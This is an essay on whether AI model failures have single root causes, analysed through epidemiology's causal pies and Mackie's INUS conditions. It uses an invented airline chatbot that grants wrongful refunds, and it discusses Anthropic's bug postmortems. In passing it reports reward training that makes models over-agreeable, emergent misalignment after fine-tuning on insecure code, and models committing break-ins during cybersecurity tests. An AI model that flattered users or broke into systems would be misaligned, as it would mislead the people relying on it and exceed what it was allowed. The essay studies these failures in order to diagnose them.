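# Do AI Model Failures Have Root Causes, or Only Combinations of Contributing Factors?

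## How models fail, and the model of sufficient and component causes

An AI model fails when it produces an output or takes an action that it should not have, such as misstating the law, giving working instructions for a weapon, or deleting a database. After a failure, developers often look for the root cause, roughly the one factor that explains what went wrong, and report the problem fixed once they have removed it. Epidemiologists, who study how disease arises in populations, by contrast mostly think that a disease occurs when several conditions come together, and that usually none of them would have produced it alone.

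If AI failures work like that too, the question "what was the root cause?" may have no single right answer. Removing one factor might end the problem, reduce it or barely affect it, depending on which other factors are present.

### Where a language model's behaviour comes from

A language model is a neural network, a program that turns input text into output text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers shape its behaviour in stages rather than writing it line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these stages, from data collection and initial training to monitoring and updates after release. The stages often overlap, and different developers sometimes carry them out, so the factors that contribute to one failure may arise in several organisations.

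In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. They then adjust the network's weights until it is good at predicting what comes next. The trained network can continue almost any kind of document, including kinds that are unsuitable for a product.

Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, or from people's preferences between answers. Using people's preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).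 A reward that differs slightly from what the developers intend strengthens the wrong behaviour. For example, if raters like answers that agree with them, training can produce a model that agrees too much.

All of that fixes the weights. The model's output also depends on the prompt and on the method for choosing words. The prompt usually joins a system prompt (standing instructions from the company running the service) to the user's message and any attached documents. The model then assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software around it picks one, often partly at random. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), which sets out the stages of development to locate where bias can enter, places this choice after deployment, alongside monitoring.

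The model also has tools, such as a search engine or a customer database, and safeguards, such as filters that block certain outputs. Developers now layer safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring to limit the damage when one fails, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A harmful output that reaches a user has therefore often got past several layers, and an investigator could blame any of them.

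"Failure" can mean one incident, such as an agent wiping a company's database. It can also mean a higher rate of errors, such as a new version of a model inventing a citation in 30 answers per 1,000 when the old version did so in 10. Medicine has the same distinction. Gerstman observes in *Selected Concepts of Cause and Prevention* that in one person a causal mechanism either completes or does not, so an individual's risk cannot be measured directly, but the average risk in a group can be counted as a proportion.

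### Rothman's causal pies

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced the model of sufficient and component causes in 1976. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) restates the model, beginning with the example of a light switch. Flipping the switch turns on the light only if there is also power, sound wiring and a working bulb. People see the switch as the sole cause because it is usually the last thing to change, and they notice the mistake only when the bulb burns out.

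A *sufficient cause* is a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the outcome. "Minimal" means that if any member is removed, the rest no longer produce the outcome. Each member is a *component cause*, which incident reports tend to call a contributing factor. The other members of the set are that component's *causal complement*. A component that belongs to every sufficient cause of the outcome is a *necessary cause*. For example, the tuberculosis bacterium is necessary for tuberculosis, though many people carry it and stay well.

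Rothman drew each sufficient cause as a pie and its components as slices. An invented case shows how this looks for a chatbot. An airline uses a chatbot for customer service, and the failure is a reply offering a refund to which the fare rules give the customer no right. Six factors matter:

- A: no filter checks refund offers against the fare rules before the reply goes out.
- B: reinforcement learning rewarded replies that customers rated highly, and the model now agrees with customers too readily.
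- C: the customer insists that a refund is due.
- D: the airline's system prompt contains an instruction to settle complaints on the spot.
- E: the fine-tuning data include old support transcripts, from a time when the airline refunded nearly everyone.
- F: the tool that looks up the current fare rules returns an error.

Suppose only three combinations produce the failure: ABC, ABD and AEF. In ABC, the model is over-agreeable and the customer is insistent. In ABD, the same over-agreeable model is instructed to settle. In AEF, the lookup fails and the model reproduces the generous policy in the old transcripts. In all three, no filter stops the reply.

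Real causal pies have more slices than this, and nobody knows all of them. Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, explains that epidemiologists usually include one component to stand for all the unspecified causes that the outcome also requires. For the chatbot, this component would include the fluent English the model acquired in pretraining.

The slices don't have to act at the same time either. Rothman and Greenland describe a person whose head injury permanently disturbs their balance, and who years later falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice are slices of the same pie. Likewise, in ABC, the reinforcement learning may have ended months before the customer typed anything.

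### What follows from the pies

Removing any slice stops that pie from causing the failure. If the airline retrains its model without the old transcripts (E), lookup errors stop leading to wrongful refunds, even though the lookup tool is as unreliable as before. Repairing the tool (F) while keeping the transcripts would work equally well. Nobody needs to identify every slice first. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, make this point about preventing disease, where blocking one component is enough to make its sufficient cause insufficient.

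Suppose the airline finds 100 wrongful refunds in its logs, 50 from ABC, 30 from ABD and 20 from AEF, and that no conversation completed two pies at once. A working filter would have prevented all 100. A better reward would have prevented 80, less insistent customers 50, and a different system prompt 30. Clean fine-tuning data would have prevented 20, and so would a reliable lookup tool. These figures add up to 300 because each failure has three causes and is counted once for each. For the same reason, attributable fractions (the shares of cases that would not have occurred without a given factor) can sum to more than 100%.

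The insistent customer (C) is a cause of failures, because 50 of them would not have happened otherwise. Insistence is not sufficient, because it causes no failure when a filter is in place. It is also not necessary, because the combinations ABD and AEF produce failures without it. Rothman and Greenland say that most of the causes medicine has identified are neither sufficient nor necessary, and that blocking one can still prevent a great deal of disease. The only necessary cause in this example is the missing filter, and it is not sufficient either, because no failure occurs if the model never drafts a wrongful refund.

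Suppose an insistent customer writes to a chatbot whose system prompt also contains the instruction to settle. ABC and ABD are now both complete in the same conversation. Removing either the insistence or the instruction would still leave one combination that produces the refund. Only the filter or a better reward would help. Because of this redundancy, in which more than one set of conditions can produce the same failure, a developer can remove a real cause and see almost no change.

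### Why the same cause looks strong in one place and weak in another

Epidemiologists usually measure a factor's strength by how much disease frequency changes when the factor enters a population. Rothman and Greenland argue that little can be learned about the mechanism from this number. Biology determines which components belong to a pie, but a component's apparent strength depends on how common its causal complement is in that population at that time.

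Two hypothetical airlines run the same chatbot without a filter. Each tests two versions of the model, one fine-tuned with the old transcripts and one without them, on 1,000 conversations per version. At both airlines, the pies ABC and ABD account for 10 wrongful refunds per 1,000 conversations with either version, and none of these refunds occur in conversations where the lookup tool fails. The airlines differ only in how often the tool fails.

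| Per 1,000 conversations | Airline 1 | Airline 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the lookup fails (F) | 10 | 190 |
| Wrongful refunds, model trained without old transcripts | 10 | 10 |
| Wrongful refunds, model trained with old transcripts (E) | 20 | 200 |
| Extra refunds due to the transcripts | 10 | 190 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 2 | 20 |

The same transcripts, acting through the same mechanism, double the failure rate at Airline 1 and multiply it by 20 at Airline 2. An investigator at Airline 2 would probably write that the root cause was outdated training data, while one at Airline 1 might list the transcripts among several minor factors. At a third airline whose lookup tool had never failed, a test would show no effect, and the transcripts would stay in the training data until the tool broke.

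The ratio also depends on the other pies. If ABC and ABD produced 190 wrongful refunds at Airline 2 instead of 10, the transcripts would still add 190, but the total would only double, from 190 to 380. So a ratio on its own is a poor guide to how much harm a factor does, and an investigator should give the difference as well.

*Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar made-up example for tuberculosis, with alcohol and overcrowding as components. The pies are identical in its two populations. Among people who do not drink, the risk without overcrowding is 0.2 in both populations. With overcrowding, it is 0.7 in the first and 0.4 in the second, so overcrowding multiplies the risk by 3.5 in the first population and by 2 in the second.

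Rothman and Greenland retell an old case from poultry farming that shows how careful observers can reach opposite conclusions. Certain strains of chicken develop yellow shanks (lower legs) if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one of them, and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. Each has correctly identified what makes the difference on their own farm. Rothman and Greenland conclude that there is no reasonable way to split the causation between genes and diet.

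Software teams can easily end up in the farmers' position. A team that compares model versions while the lookup tool is permanently down will blame the training data, but a team that runs one version while the tool goes up and down will blame the tool.

The factor that explains the differences may not be the best one to change, either. Pearce and Vandenbroucke give the example of phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that can cause intellectual disability. It requires both certain gene variants and a diet high in phenylalanine, a component of protein. Nearly everyone eats such a diet, so genes account for almost all the variation in who gets the disease, and people think of it as purely genetic. Yet doctors prevent the harm by changing the diet, because they cannot practically change the genes. A developer can at least retrain a large model, but changing a prompt or repairing a tool may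 be far cheaper.

### Chance, and what a test can reveal

Rothman's pies are deterministic, meaning that the outcome follows once every slice is in place. Chatbots do not seem to work this way, because they pick words partly at random and may give a wrongful refund on one attempt and a correct answer on the next, from the same prompt. One way to account for this randomness is to count the random draw as part of the unspecified slice. Another, which Dammann, in *Etiological Explanations*, takes from earlier critics of the model, is to treat the components as jointly raising the probability of the outcome instead of guaranteeing it. The choice makes little difference to investigators, provided that they measure rates over many attempts and do not rely on a single rerun.

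A more serious limit is that nobody observes the pies themselves. Chance aside, running one conversation with a factor present and again with it absent has four possible results: the failure occurs both times, only with the factor, only without it, or never. Three kinds of pie can produce these results: those that require the factor, those that require its absence, and those that don't involve it. The other components of each kind may or may not be in place, which makes eight possible situations. By Suzuki's equations, the failure occurs both times in five of the eight. Failure both times can therefore mean that the factor played no part, or that it completed one pie while another was already complete.

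*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* concludes from this sort of ambiguity that Rothman's model is more useful for thinking about causes than for inferring them from data. That seems right as a default, though statistical tests for interaction can sometimes establish that a sufficient cause containing two particular factors exists. Developers also have an advantage over epidemiologists, who cannot observe the same person both with and without a lifetime of smoking. A developer who has kept the records can often replay the same conversation thousands of times with one thing changed.

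### Mackie's INUS conditions

The philosopher J. L. Mackie published a very similar analysis eleven years before Rothman. His *Causes and Conditions* (1965) starts with a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. They cannot mean that the short circuit was necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house on fire. They also cannot mean that it was sufficient, since the house would not have caught fire if there had been no flammable material nearby or if a sprinkler had been in the right spot.

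Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, which stands for an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that was itself unnecessary but sufficient. The short circuit was necessary only in the sense that the rest of that particular condition would not have been sufficient without it.

Mackie writes all the ways the fire could start as "ABC or DEF or GHI" and so on, where each group of letters is a minimal sufficient condition. To define an INUS condition, he shortens this to (AX or Y), where A is the factor in question, X is the rest of its group, and Y is all the other groups. A is an INUS condition of an outcome if, for some X and some Y, (AX or Y) is necessary and sufficient for the outcome, but neither A nor X is sufficient alone.

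Mackie's terms translate almost directly into Rothman's. Each group is a pie, and X is the causal complement. For the airline, the full formula is "ABC or ABD or AEF". For the old transcripts, X is the missing filter together with the lookup error, and Y is "ABC or ABD". Mackie also allows an INUS condition to appear in every group, as the missing filter does, which makes it a necessary cause. His example is the yellow fever virus. Like Rothman, he thinks people can know that something is a cause without being able to specify X or Y.

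It is unclear whether Rothman got the idea from Mackie. Shimonovich and colleagues trace Rothman's causal pies to Mackie's definition, but Dammann says only that it may have inspired Rothman. Suzuki also mentions similar models in law and psychology, so it would not be surprising if Rothman had arrived at the idea independently.

The accounts differ slightly over single events. For Mackie, the claim that A caused this fire usually implies that A and the rest of its group were present, and that every group without A was incomplete. He considers a case where lightning strikes a barn full of straw just as a tramp's burning cigarette lands in it, and either would have been enough to start the fire. Mackie thinks people hesitate to call either one the cause, and that ordinary usage has no settled rule for such cases.

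The conversation with both an insistent customer and an instruction to settle is of this type. On Mackie's account, neither of those factors caused the refund, but the over-agreeable training did, because it belongs to both complete groups. His example is a cricket team whose wicket-keeper, also a good batsman, is injured. The team loses his batting, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either loss would have decided the match, and the injury caused both. The pie model can represent such a case as two complete pies. But Rothman and Greenland define a cause as something without which the disease would not have occurred when it did, so the insistence and the instruction don't count as causes under their definition either.

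A condition can also be logically sufficient for an event without causing it. *Minimal Sufficient Causation and Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) gives the example of a sound that occurs when and only when someone blows a whistle. The sound guarantees that someone blew the whistle, but it did not cause them to blow it. An entry in the airline's record of wrongful refunds likewise guarantees that a wrongful refund occurred, but did not cause it. Rothman and Greenland exclude such cases by requiring a cause to come before its effect, while Mackie takes up the direction of causation later in his paper.

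Mackie adds an idea that the pies lack, the *causal field*, which is the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. If someone asks why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life, a dose of radiation may be the cause. It cannot be the cause if the question is why he developed cancer when other men with the same exposure did not, because everyone in that field had it. The two poultry farmers were using different causal fields without noticing. Similarly, training data cannot explain why a chatbot offered a wrongful refund in this conversation and not in the one before, because the data were the same for both, but they can explain why this version does it more often than the previous version.

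## What "root cause" can mean, and the arguments for and against the term

Rothman's model has sufficient causes, each made up of component causes, but no root cause. Removing any component stops that sufficient cause from producing the outcome, so anyone who calls one component the root cause needs a further reason for choosing it. People use several such reasons, which lead to different answers.

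The airline chatbot's wrongful refunds show how different the combinations of factors behind the same failure can be. In ABC, the chatbot has no filter (A), its training made it over-agreeable (B), and the customer is insistent (C). In ABD, an instruction to settle (D) takes the place of the customer's insistence. AEF shares only the missing filter with the other two, and its other factors are old support transcripts (E) and a failed fare-rule lookup (F).

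### Necessary causes, chains and stopping points

In the strictest sense, a root cause is a necessary cause, which for the airline is the missing filter. This definition is useful in practice because removing a necessary cause ends the failure, however many other combinations exist. But necessary causes are often uninformative. The chatbot's fluent English is also necessary, and so is the airline's decision to run a chatbot. Whether a cause is necessary also depends on how broadly the investigator describes the failure. If "wrongful refunds" includes those that staff grant by telephone, the missing filter is no longer necessary.

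Another common meaning is the earliest link in a chain of causes. Investigators often look for it with the "five whys", asking why the failure happened, then why that happened, and so on about five times. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) calls the method one of the most widely taught approaches to root cause analysis in healthcare, and says its popularity does not come from evidence that it works.

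Suppose an investigator traces the causes of one ABC refund. The chatbot offered the refund because it agreed with an insistent customer. It agreed because reinforcement learning had rewarded replies that customers rated highly, and the developer used customer ratings because they were cheap to collect. A second investigator says the same refund went out because no filter checked the reply, and that the launch date left no time to build one. Both explanations are true, but at each step the investigator follows one cause and drops the others. Neither chain has an obvious end, since budgets and launch dates have causes too.

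One way to end the chain is to stop at the first link the investigator could have changed, so the root cause depends on who is investigating. An airline that buys its model from a developer cannot change the reward, so it will stop at its own prompt or the missing filter. The developer, who may never see the prompt, will stop at the reward. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes the same thing in hospitals, where a team may end its analysis at "a cause of mutual convenience" that leaves out anything outside the organisation's remit. Drug and equipment suppliers contribute to accidents, but a hospital has little power over them, and its reports may put the responsibility back on the hospital.

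Ending an investigation at a cause one can act on is reasonable when the aim is to decide what to do next. The result misleads readers who take it as a finding about the failure, because another organisation could examine the same refund and correctly name a different cause.

### The departure from normal

Engineers who diagnose machines often look for the part that stopped behaving as it usually does. Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems*, ask whether the failure would still have occurred if one subsystem had behaved normally at a given moment. Their formal definition starts from a classifier that marks each run of the system as faulty (1) or not (0). A change to the system, or a set of changes, is a root cause if

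*average fault score with the change − average fault score without it > 0.*

This is a weak condition. Any factor that raises the failure rate meets it, so one failure can have many root causes.

The idea works well for AEF. If the lookup tool fails in 10 of every 1,000 conversations, each failure is a clear departure from normal, and restoring the tool would have prevented the refund. But nothing unusual happens in ABC. The model is as agreeable as usual, there has never been a filter, and customers often insist. A method that learned what is normal from this chatbot's own records would find nothing wrong, so the investigator needs another standard, such as a written policy on how the chatbot should behave.

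Weilbach and colleagues also rank the candidates. The exact ranking would use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that credits each player with the average of what they add to every possible group of other players. The number of groups grows exponentially, so the researchers test one change at a time and ignore interactions, because they consider several root causes very unlikely to occur at exactly the same time. That assumption may be reasonable for a factory, but in a conversation that completes both ABC and ABD, the insistence and the instruction would each get a low score.

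### The minimal definitive root cause

The most exact definition comes from Lourenço, Freire and Shasha (2020), in *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines*. A pipeline here is a series of steps that loads data, trains a model and scores it. It has properties, such as the dataset and the software version, and each run gives every property a value. An evaluation procedure then labels the run "succeed" or "fail". The definition has three stages:

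- A *hypothetical root cause* is a set of conditions on the properties, joined by "and", that at least one failed run satisfies and no successful run satisfies, among the runs so far.
- It is a *definitive root cause* if no combination of the property values already seen satisfies it and succeeds.
- It is a *minimal* definitive root cause if no proper subset of its conditions is also a definitive root cause.

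In their worked example, a run succeeds if it scores at least 0.6. Two runs with version 1.0 of a software library score 0.9 and 0.8, while a run with version 2.0 and an algorithm called gradient boosting scores 0.2. Either the algorithm or the version could have caused the low score. The method first tests gradient boosting on another dataset with both versions. The score is 0.2 with version 2.0 but 0.7 with version 1.0, so gradient boosting is not a root cause. The method then tries version 2.0 with two other algorithms, which score 0.3 and 0.1, and reports "version equals 2.0" as the definitive root cause. Strictly, the example stops a little early, because two datasets and three algorithms allow six combinations with version 2.0 and the runs cover only four.

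The same definition gives a different kind of answer for the airline. Suppose the developer tests the chatbot without a filter and with a working lookup tool, varying only B, C and D:

| Over-agreeable training (B) | Insistent customer (C) | Instruction to settle (D) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fail |
| Yes | Yes | No | Fail |
| Yes | No | Yes | Fail |
| Yes | No | No | Succeed |
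| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Succeed |

"B and C" is a definitive root cause because every run with both fails. It is also minimal, because neither part is definitive by itself. The fourth row has B and succeeds, and C causes no failure without B. The same goes for "B and D". C and D together are not definitive, because they cause no failure without B. The set "B, C and D" is definitive but not minimal.

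So there are two minimal definitive root causes, and each is a combination. They are sufficient causes in Rothman's sense, limited to the settings the developer varied. Lourenço and colleagues accept this result. In another of their examples, the method returns two sets of three conditions with one condition in common, and they say both sets should receive attention. They therefore use "root cause" for a whole combination (Rothman's pie), while most incident reports use it for a single factor (a slice).

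The missing filter does not appear in either answer because no run had a filter. If the developer adds runs with a filter, "B and C" no longer guarantees failure, and the answers become ABC and ABD. This is another example of Mackie's causal field, in which anything that stays constant across the comparison cannot show up as a cause.

A single success while the proposed cause is present refutes a definitive root cause. This test is too strict for a model that picks its words partly at random. A developer can avoid this problem by treating a batch of many attempts as one run, and counting the batch as a failure if its error rate exceeds a threshold.

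### The case against the term

The physician Richard Cook rejects the idea of root causes in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He argues that systems such as hospitals and power plants have so many layers of defence that an accident requires several small faults at once. Each fault is necessary but only the combination is sufficient, so there is no isolated cause to find. Cook thinks people name one anyway out of a social need to blame something specific.

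Kitchen Soap's blog post *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) takes up the argument. It also quotes Cook and three other safety researchers as saying that the conditions that combine in an accident are usually ones people associate with success. The instruction to settle complaints on the spot is such a condition, since it probably pleases customers on most days and nobody would list it as a fault. Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025) goes further and proposes that investigators of software incidents treat interactions, instead of causes, as the basic unit.

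Cook's premise fits the pies, as long as "necessary" means necessary for this accident and not for every accident of the kind. But the conclusion does not quite follow, because someone may have a good reason to single out one factor even when the factors were only jointly sufficient.

Cook also argues that remedies aimed at the last step before an accident achieve little, because the same combination of factors was very unlikely to recur anyway, and that they often make the system more complex. The first point seems less true of chatbots. When a model holds thousands of conversations a day, the same combination can recur every hour, so blocking it may prevent many failures.

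Peerally and colleagues make a more practical case against the name "root cause analysis", which they think implies that investigators will find one cause or a small number. In their main example, a patient received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. There were two lenses in the operating room, and an assistant had brought in the wrong one. Investigators blamed the presence of more than one lens and a failure to double-check. The hospital responded with training, better documentation, a poster and a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens. A year later, another patient there received the wrong lens, which the surgeon had chosen.

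This investigation named two contributing factors rather than a single root cause, and one of them, the second lens, looks like a good target for a fix. But none of the measures that Peerally and colleagues list would have kept a second lens out of the room. So an investigation can list several contributing factors and still lead to a weak fix. Peerally and colleagues report that hospitals tend to settle for reminders and other administrative measures, and that estimates of the share of recommended actions they carry out range from 45% to 70%. Even so, they call root cause analysis promising and want trained investigators to do it better.

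### The case for singling out one cause

Like Cook, many philosophers have thought that no condition deserves special status. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis called the habit of picking one condition "invidious discrimination". Bebb and Beebee call this concept of causation egalitarian in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*. On this view, the electricity reaching a laptop causes an email to be sent just as much as the writer pressing "send" does.

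The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed instead that people's judgements about what is normal affect which condition they call the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe develop this idea in *Cause and Norm* (2009), which discusses an experiment about a receptionist's desk. Administrative assistants may take pens from the desk, but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen for an important message. Both actions were needed to produce the problem. Participants rated how far they agreed that each person had caused it, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

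Hitchcock and Knobe argue that this habit is useful. A student who failed an exam could have avoided failing if she had drunk less the night before, or if a lion had eaten the teacher, but only the first possibility is worth considering. When people imagine replacing something abnormal with something normal, they tend to find a change they could sensibly make. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen, so a chatbot that is over-agreeable every day can still count as abnormal if its behavior violates some standard.

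Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, also concludes that these choices are not arbitrary, and discusses a formula from Icard and colleagues that predicts many of them. Let *p* be how often a factor is present. Let *N* be the probability that removing it would have prevented the outcome, and *S* the probability that adding it where it was absent would have produced the outcome. The factor's strength is then

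*(1 − p) × N + p × S.*

If an outcome needs two factors, *N* is 1 for each, and *S* is the frequency of the other factor, *q*. The strength is then 1 − *p* + *pq*, which is higher for the rarer factor. In the AEF refunds, suppose the lookup fails in 1% of conversations and the old transcripts are a factor in all of them. The lookup error scores 1 − 0.01 + 0.01 = 1 and the transcripts score 1 − 1 + 0.01 = 0.01, so people would call the lookup error the cause.

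If either of two factors is enough on its own and both are present, *N* is 0, *S* is 1 and the strength is *p*, so people favour the more common factor. In the conversation with both an insistent customer and an instruction to settle, they would pick the instruction as the cause if it is in every prompt and only some customers insist.

By the same formula, the missing filter also scores only 0.01 for the AEF refunds, although a filter would have prevented all of them. The cause that stands out as abnormal is therefore not always the best one to repair. In phenylketonuria, for example, the genes stand out, but doctors change the patient's diet. Woodward acknowledges that people sometimes select causes they should not select if they want the best intervention.

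Woodward's work offers two other grounds for preferring one cause, and neither depends on how rare the cause is. The first is stability, the extent to which a causal relationship continues to hold when other things change. A poison that kills most people who swallow it does so whether poisonings are common or rare, and a claim about it also holds in new places. The second is specificity, which means roughly that a cause affects this outcome and few others, or that different changes to the cause produce correspondingly different effects. A radio's tuning dial is a more specific cause of what someone hears than its power switch. Both features matter for repair, because removing a stable cause should help even in untested conditions, and removing a specific one should do little damage elsewhere.

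### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the confusing mixture of reports "didn't point to any single cause". Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the reports to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

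The first bug, introduced on August 5, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests until August 29, when a routine change to how the company spread traffic across servers made it far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. Engineers corrected the routing on September 4.

On August 25, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips made the models occasionally favour very unlikely words, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. Engineers reversed that change on September 2. The remaining bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips. New code for choosing the next word triggered the bug in late August, and the software's search for the most probable words then sometimes gave completely wrong results.

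"Root cause" fits the routing error and the wrong setting well. Each began on a known date, when someone changed something, so there was earlier behaviour to compare with. The correct behaviour was not in doubt. Engineers could undo each change without altering the model's weights, which is close to a removal test. The causal complement was little more than ordinary traffic, so each fault could do harm without a rare customer or an odd prompt. The traffic change of August 29 was a contributing factor, but it would have been harmless without the routing error.

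These were three root causes of three problems, so "worse answers" had no single root cause. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of the incident, uses the plural "root causes".

The compiler bug is a less clear-cut case. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision, fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because they believed they had dealt with the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug, which now began to affect users. In Rothman's terms, the bug had been one slice of an incomplete pie, and removing the workaround helped complete it. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4,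 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It also replaced the faulty operation with an exact one, which was slightly slower.

A later case is closer to the airline's. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, again describes three separate changes behind a wave of complaints, this time about its coding product. One was an instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short. It had a known date and was easy to delete, but it hurt the quality of the code "in combination with other prompt changes". Weeks of testing had shown no problem. Engineers found it by removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

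### Whether learned behaviour is like this

Behaviour that a model learns in training usually lacks most of these features. Over-agreeableness may build up over many small adjustments to the weights, with no single change that a developer could undo. Both pretraining text and human ratings could encourage it. The correct behaviour is also harder to specify, because there is no exact amount by which a chatbot should agree with its customers, whereas a router has a right server for each request. The causal complement varies too, because the behaviour may appear with some prompts and not others. In 2026, Anthropic looked for the root cause of break-ins that its models had committed during cybersecurity tests and found no single one.

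There are exceptions. Suppose a program that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning has a bug that gives full marks to any answer containing the word "refund", and the trained model offers wrongful refunds. The developer can identify when and where the bug was introduced, and everyone can agree that it is wrong. If the developer trains a second model, correcting only the bug, and that model offers no wrongful refunds on a wide range of prompts, "root cause" seems a fair description of the bug.

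Even then, the case differs from the routing error, where new requests went to the right servers once Anthropic's engineers had corrected the routing. Correcting the scoring program does not change a model that has already finished training, because the behaviour is now in its weights. The developer has to retrain the model or block the behaviour in some other way, and then test whether it is gone.

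## Defining the failure, the population and the comparison

An airline that wants to know why its chatbot offers wrongful refunds has to decide what counts as a wrongful offer. The chatbot might offer a refund and withdraw it two messages later, or repeat the same wrongful offer five times. The failure rate therefore depends on whether the investigator counts replies, conversations or customers.

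Whether a factor appears to make a difference also depends on the time limit. Poole (2010), in *How many are affected?*, warns that a factor can affect an outcome's occurrence without changing its risk over the study period, and asks epidemiologists to make the time scale explicit. Suppose an insistent customer gets a wrongful refund in the third message, when a more patient one would have got it in the tenth. Insistence made the failure happen sooner, but a count of conversations that contain a wrongful refund will show no difference.

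### One incident or a high rate

Suppose the airline switched to a new, over-agreeable model at the start of this month, and the chatbot now offers wrongful refunds in 40 of every 1,000 conversations. The airline could ask why the chatbot offered one customer a refund, or why the rate is so high.

Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, separated these two questions for medicine. He compared the blood pressure of Kenyan nomads with that of London civil servants. Blood pressure varied among the men within each group, perhaps for much the same, mainly genetic, reasons in both groups. But those reasons could not explain why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads. If everyone in a population shares a cause, comparing its sick members with its healthy ones will not reveal that cause. For example, Rose argued that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a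 day, researchers making such comparisons would conclude that lung cancer was genetic.

The airline's logs have the same limitation, because every conversation this month used the same model and system prompt, with no filter. An investigator who works only from transcripts is therefore likely to blame something that varies, such as the customer's message.

### Which population

A rate also needs a population, the set of cases it covers. For a chatbot, the population could be repeated answers to one prompt, all the prompts customers send, all the companies that use the model, or all the models the same training process might have produced.

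Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, list several reasons why the measured effect of a treatment varies. Individuals differ, repeats of the same study may give different results, chance affects each outcome, and measurements contain errors. For an AI model, these correspond roughly to differences between prompts, between training runs and between sampled answers, and to grading errors. They find that averages of an effect taken over different sources of variation can even have opposite signs.

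The size of an effect can depend heavily on the population chosen. In a hypothetical study by Suzuki, an exposure raises the risk of disease by 5 percentage points among exposed people, but would raise it by 15 points among unexposed people and by 9 points in the whole population. The effects differ because the two groups contain different proportions of susceptible people. Likewise, deleting the instruction to settle complaints might prevent few refunds at the airlines that use it, even if adding it at the other airlines would cause many.

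The choice of prompts can change a rate just as much. Emergent misalignment is a failure in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers who discovered it reported results on eight questions they had selected afterwards for showing interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those questions, against 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The results on the eight questions are good evidence that the failure exists, but a poor guide to how common it is.

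### Compared with what

The airline's prompt already contained the instruction to settle before the new model arrived, and about a tenth of its customers are insistent. Here are four comparisons it could make:

| Comparison | Wrongful refunds per 1,000 conversations | Factor that differs |
|---|---|---|
| This month and last month, when the airline used the old model | 40 and 4 | Over-agreeable training |
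| The new model with and without the instruction to settle | 40 and 10 | The instruction |
| This airline and another with the same model and prompt, but with a filter | 40 and 0 | The missing filter |
| Insistent customers and other customers, this month | 220 and 20 | The customer's insistence |

Four investigators could each make a different one of these comparisons and report the factor in the last column as the root cause, while agreeing on all the facts. In Mackie's terms, they have chosen different causal fields. The best choice depends on the decision the airline faces. It should compare the two months if it is considering going back to the old model, and the rates with and without the instruction if it is rewriting the prompt.

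The airline could also compare its chatbot with an ideal one that never breaks the fare rules. By that standard, all 40 refunds are failures, as were last month's 4. But this comparison does not single out any factor, because the ideal chatbot could differ from the real one in many ways.

A comparison can also change too much at once. If the airline deletes its whole system prompt, the chatbot loses the instruction to settle and everything else it was told about its job, and any of these losses could change the refund rate. Schreiber and Goldstein dealt with a similar problem in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards, so they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. If they had used the original model instead, they would have blamed the insecure code for some damage that any fine-tuning might do.

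### When the same prompt gives different answers

Rothman's pies are deterministic, but a chatbot might offer a refund on only three of ten attempts at the same prompt. *Probabilistic Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that if nothing determines that an event will occur, nothing can be part of a sufficient condition for it. Taken literally, this would mean that such a refund has no component causes.

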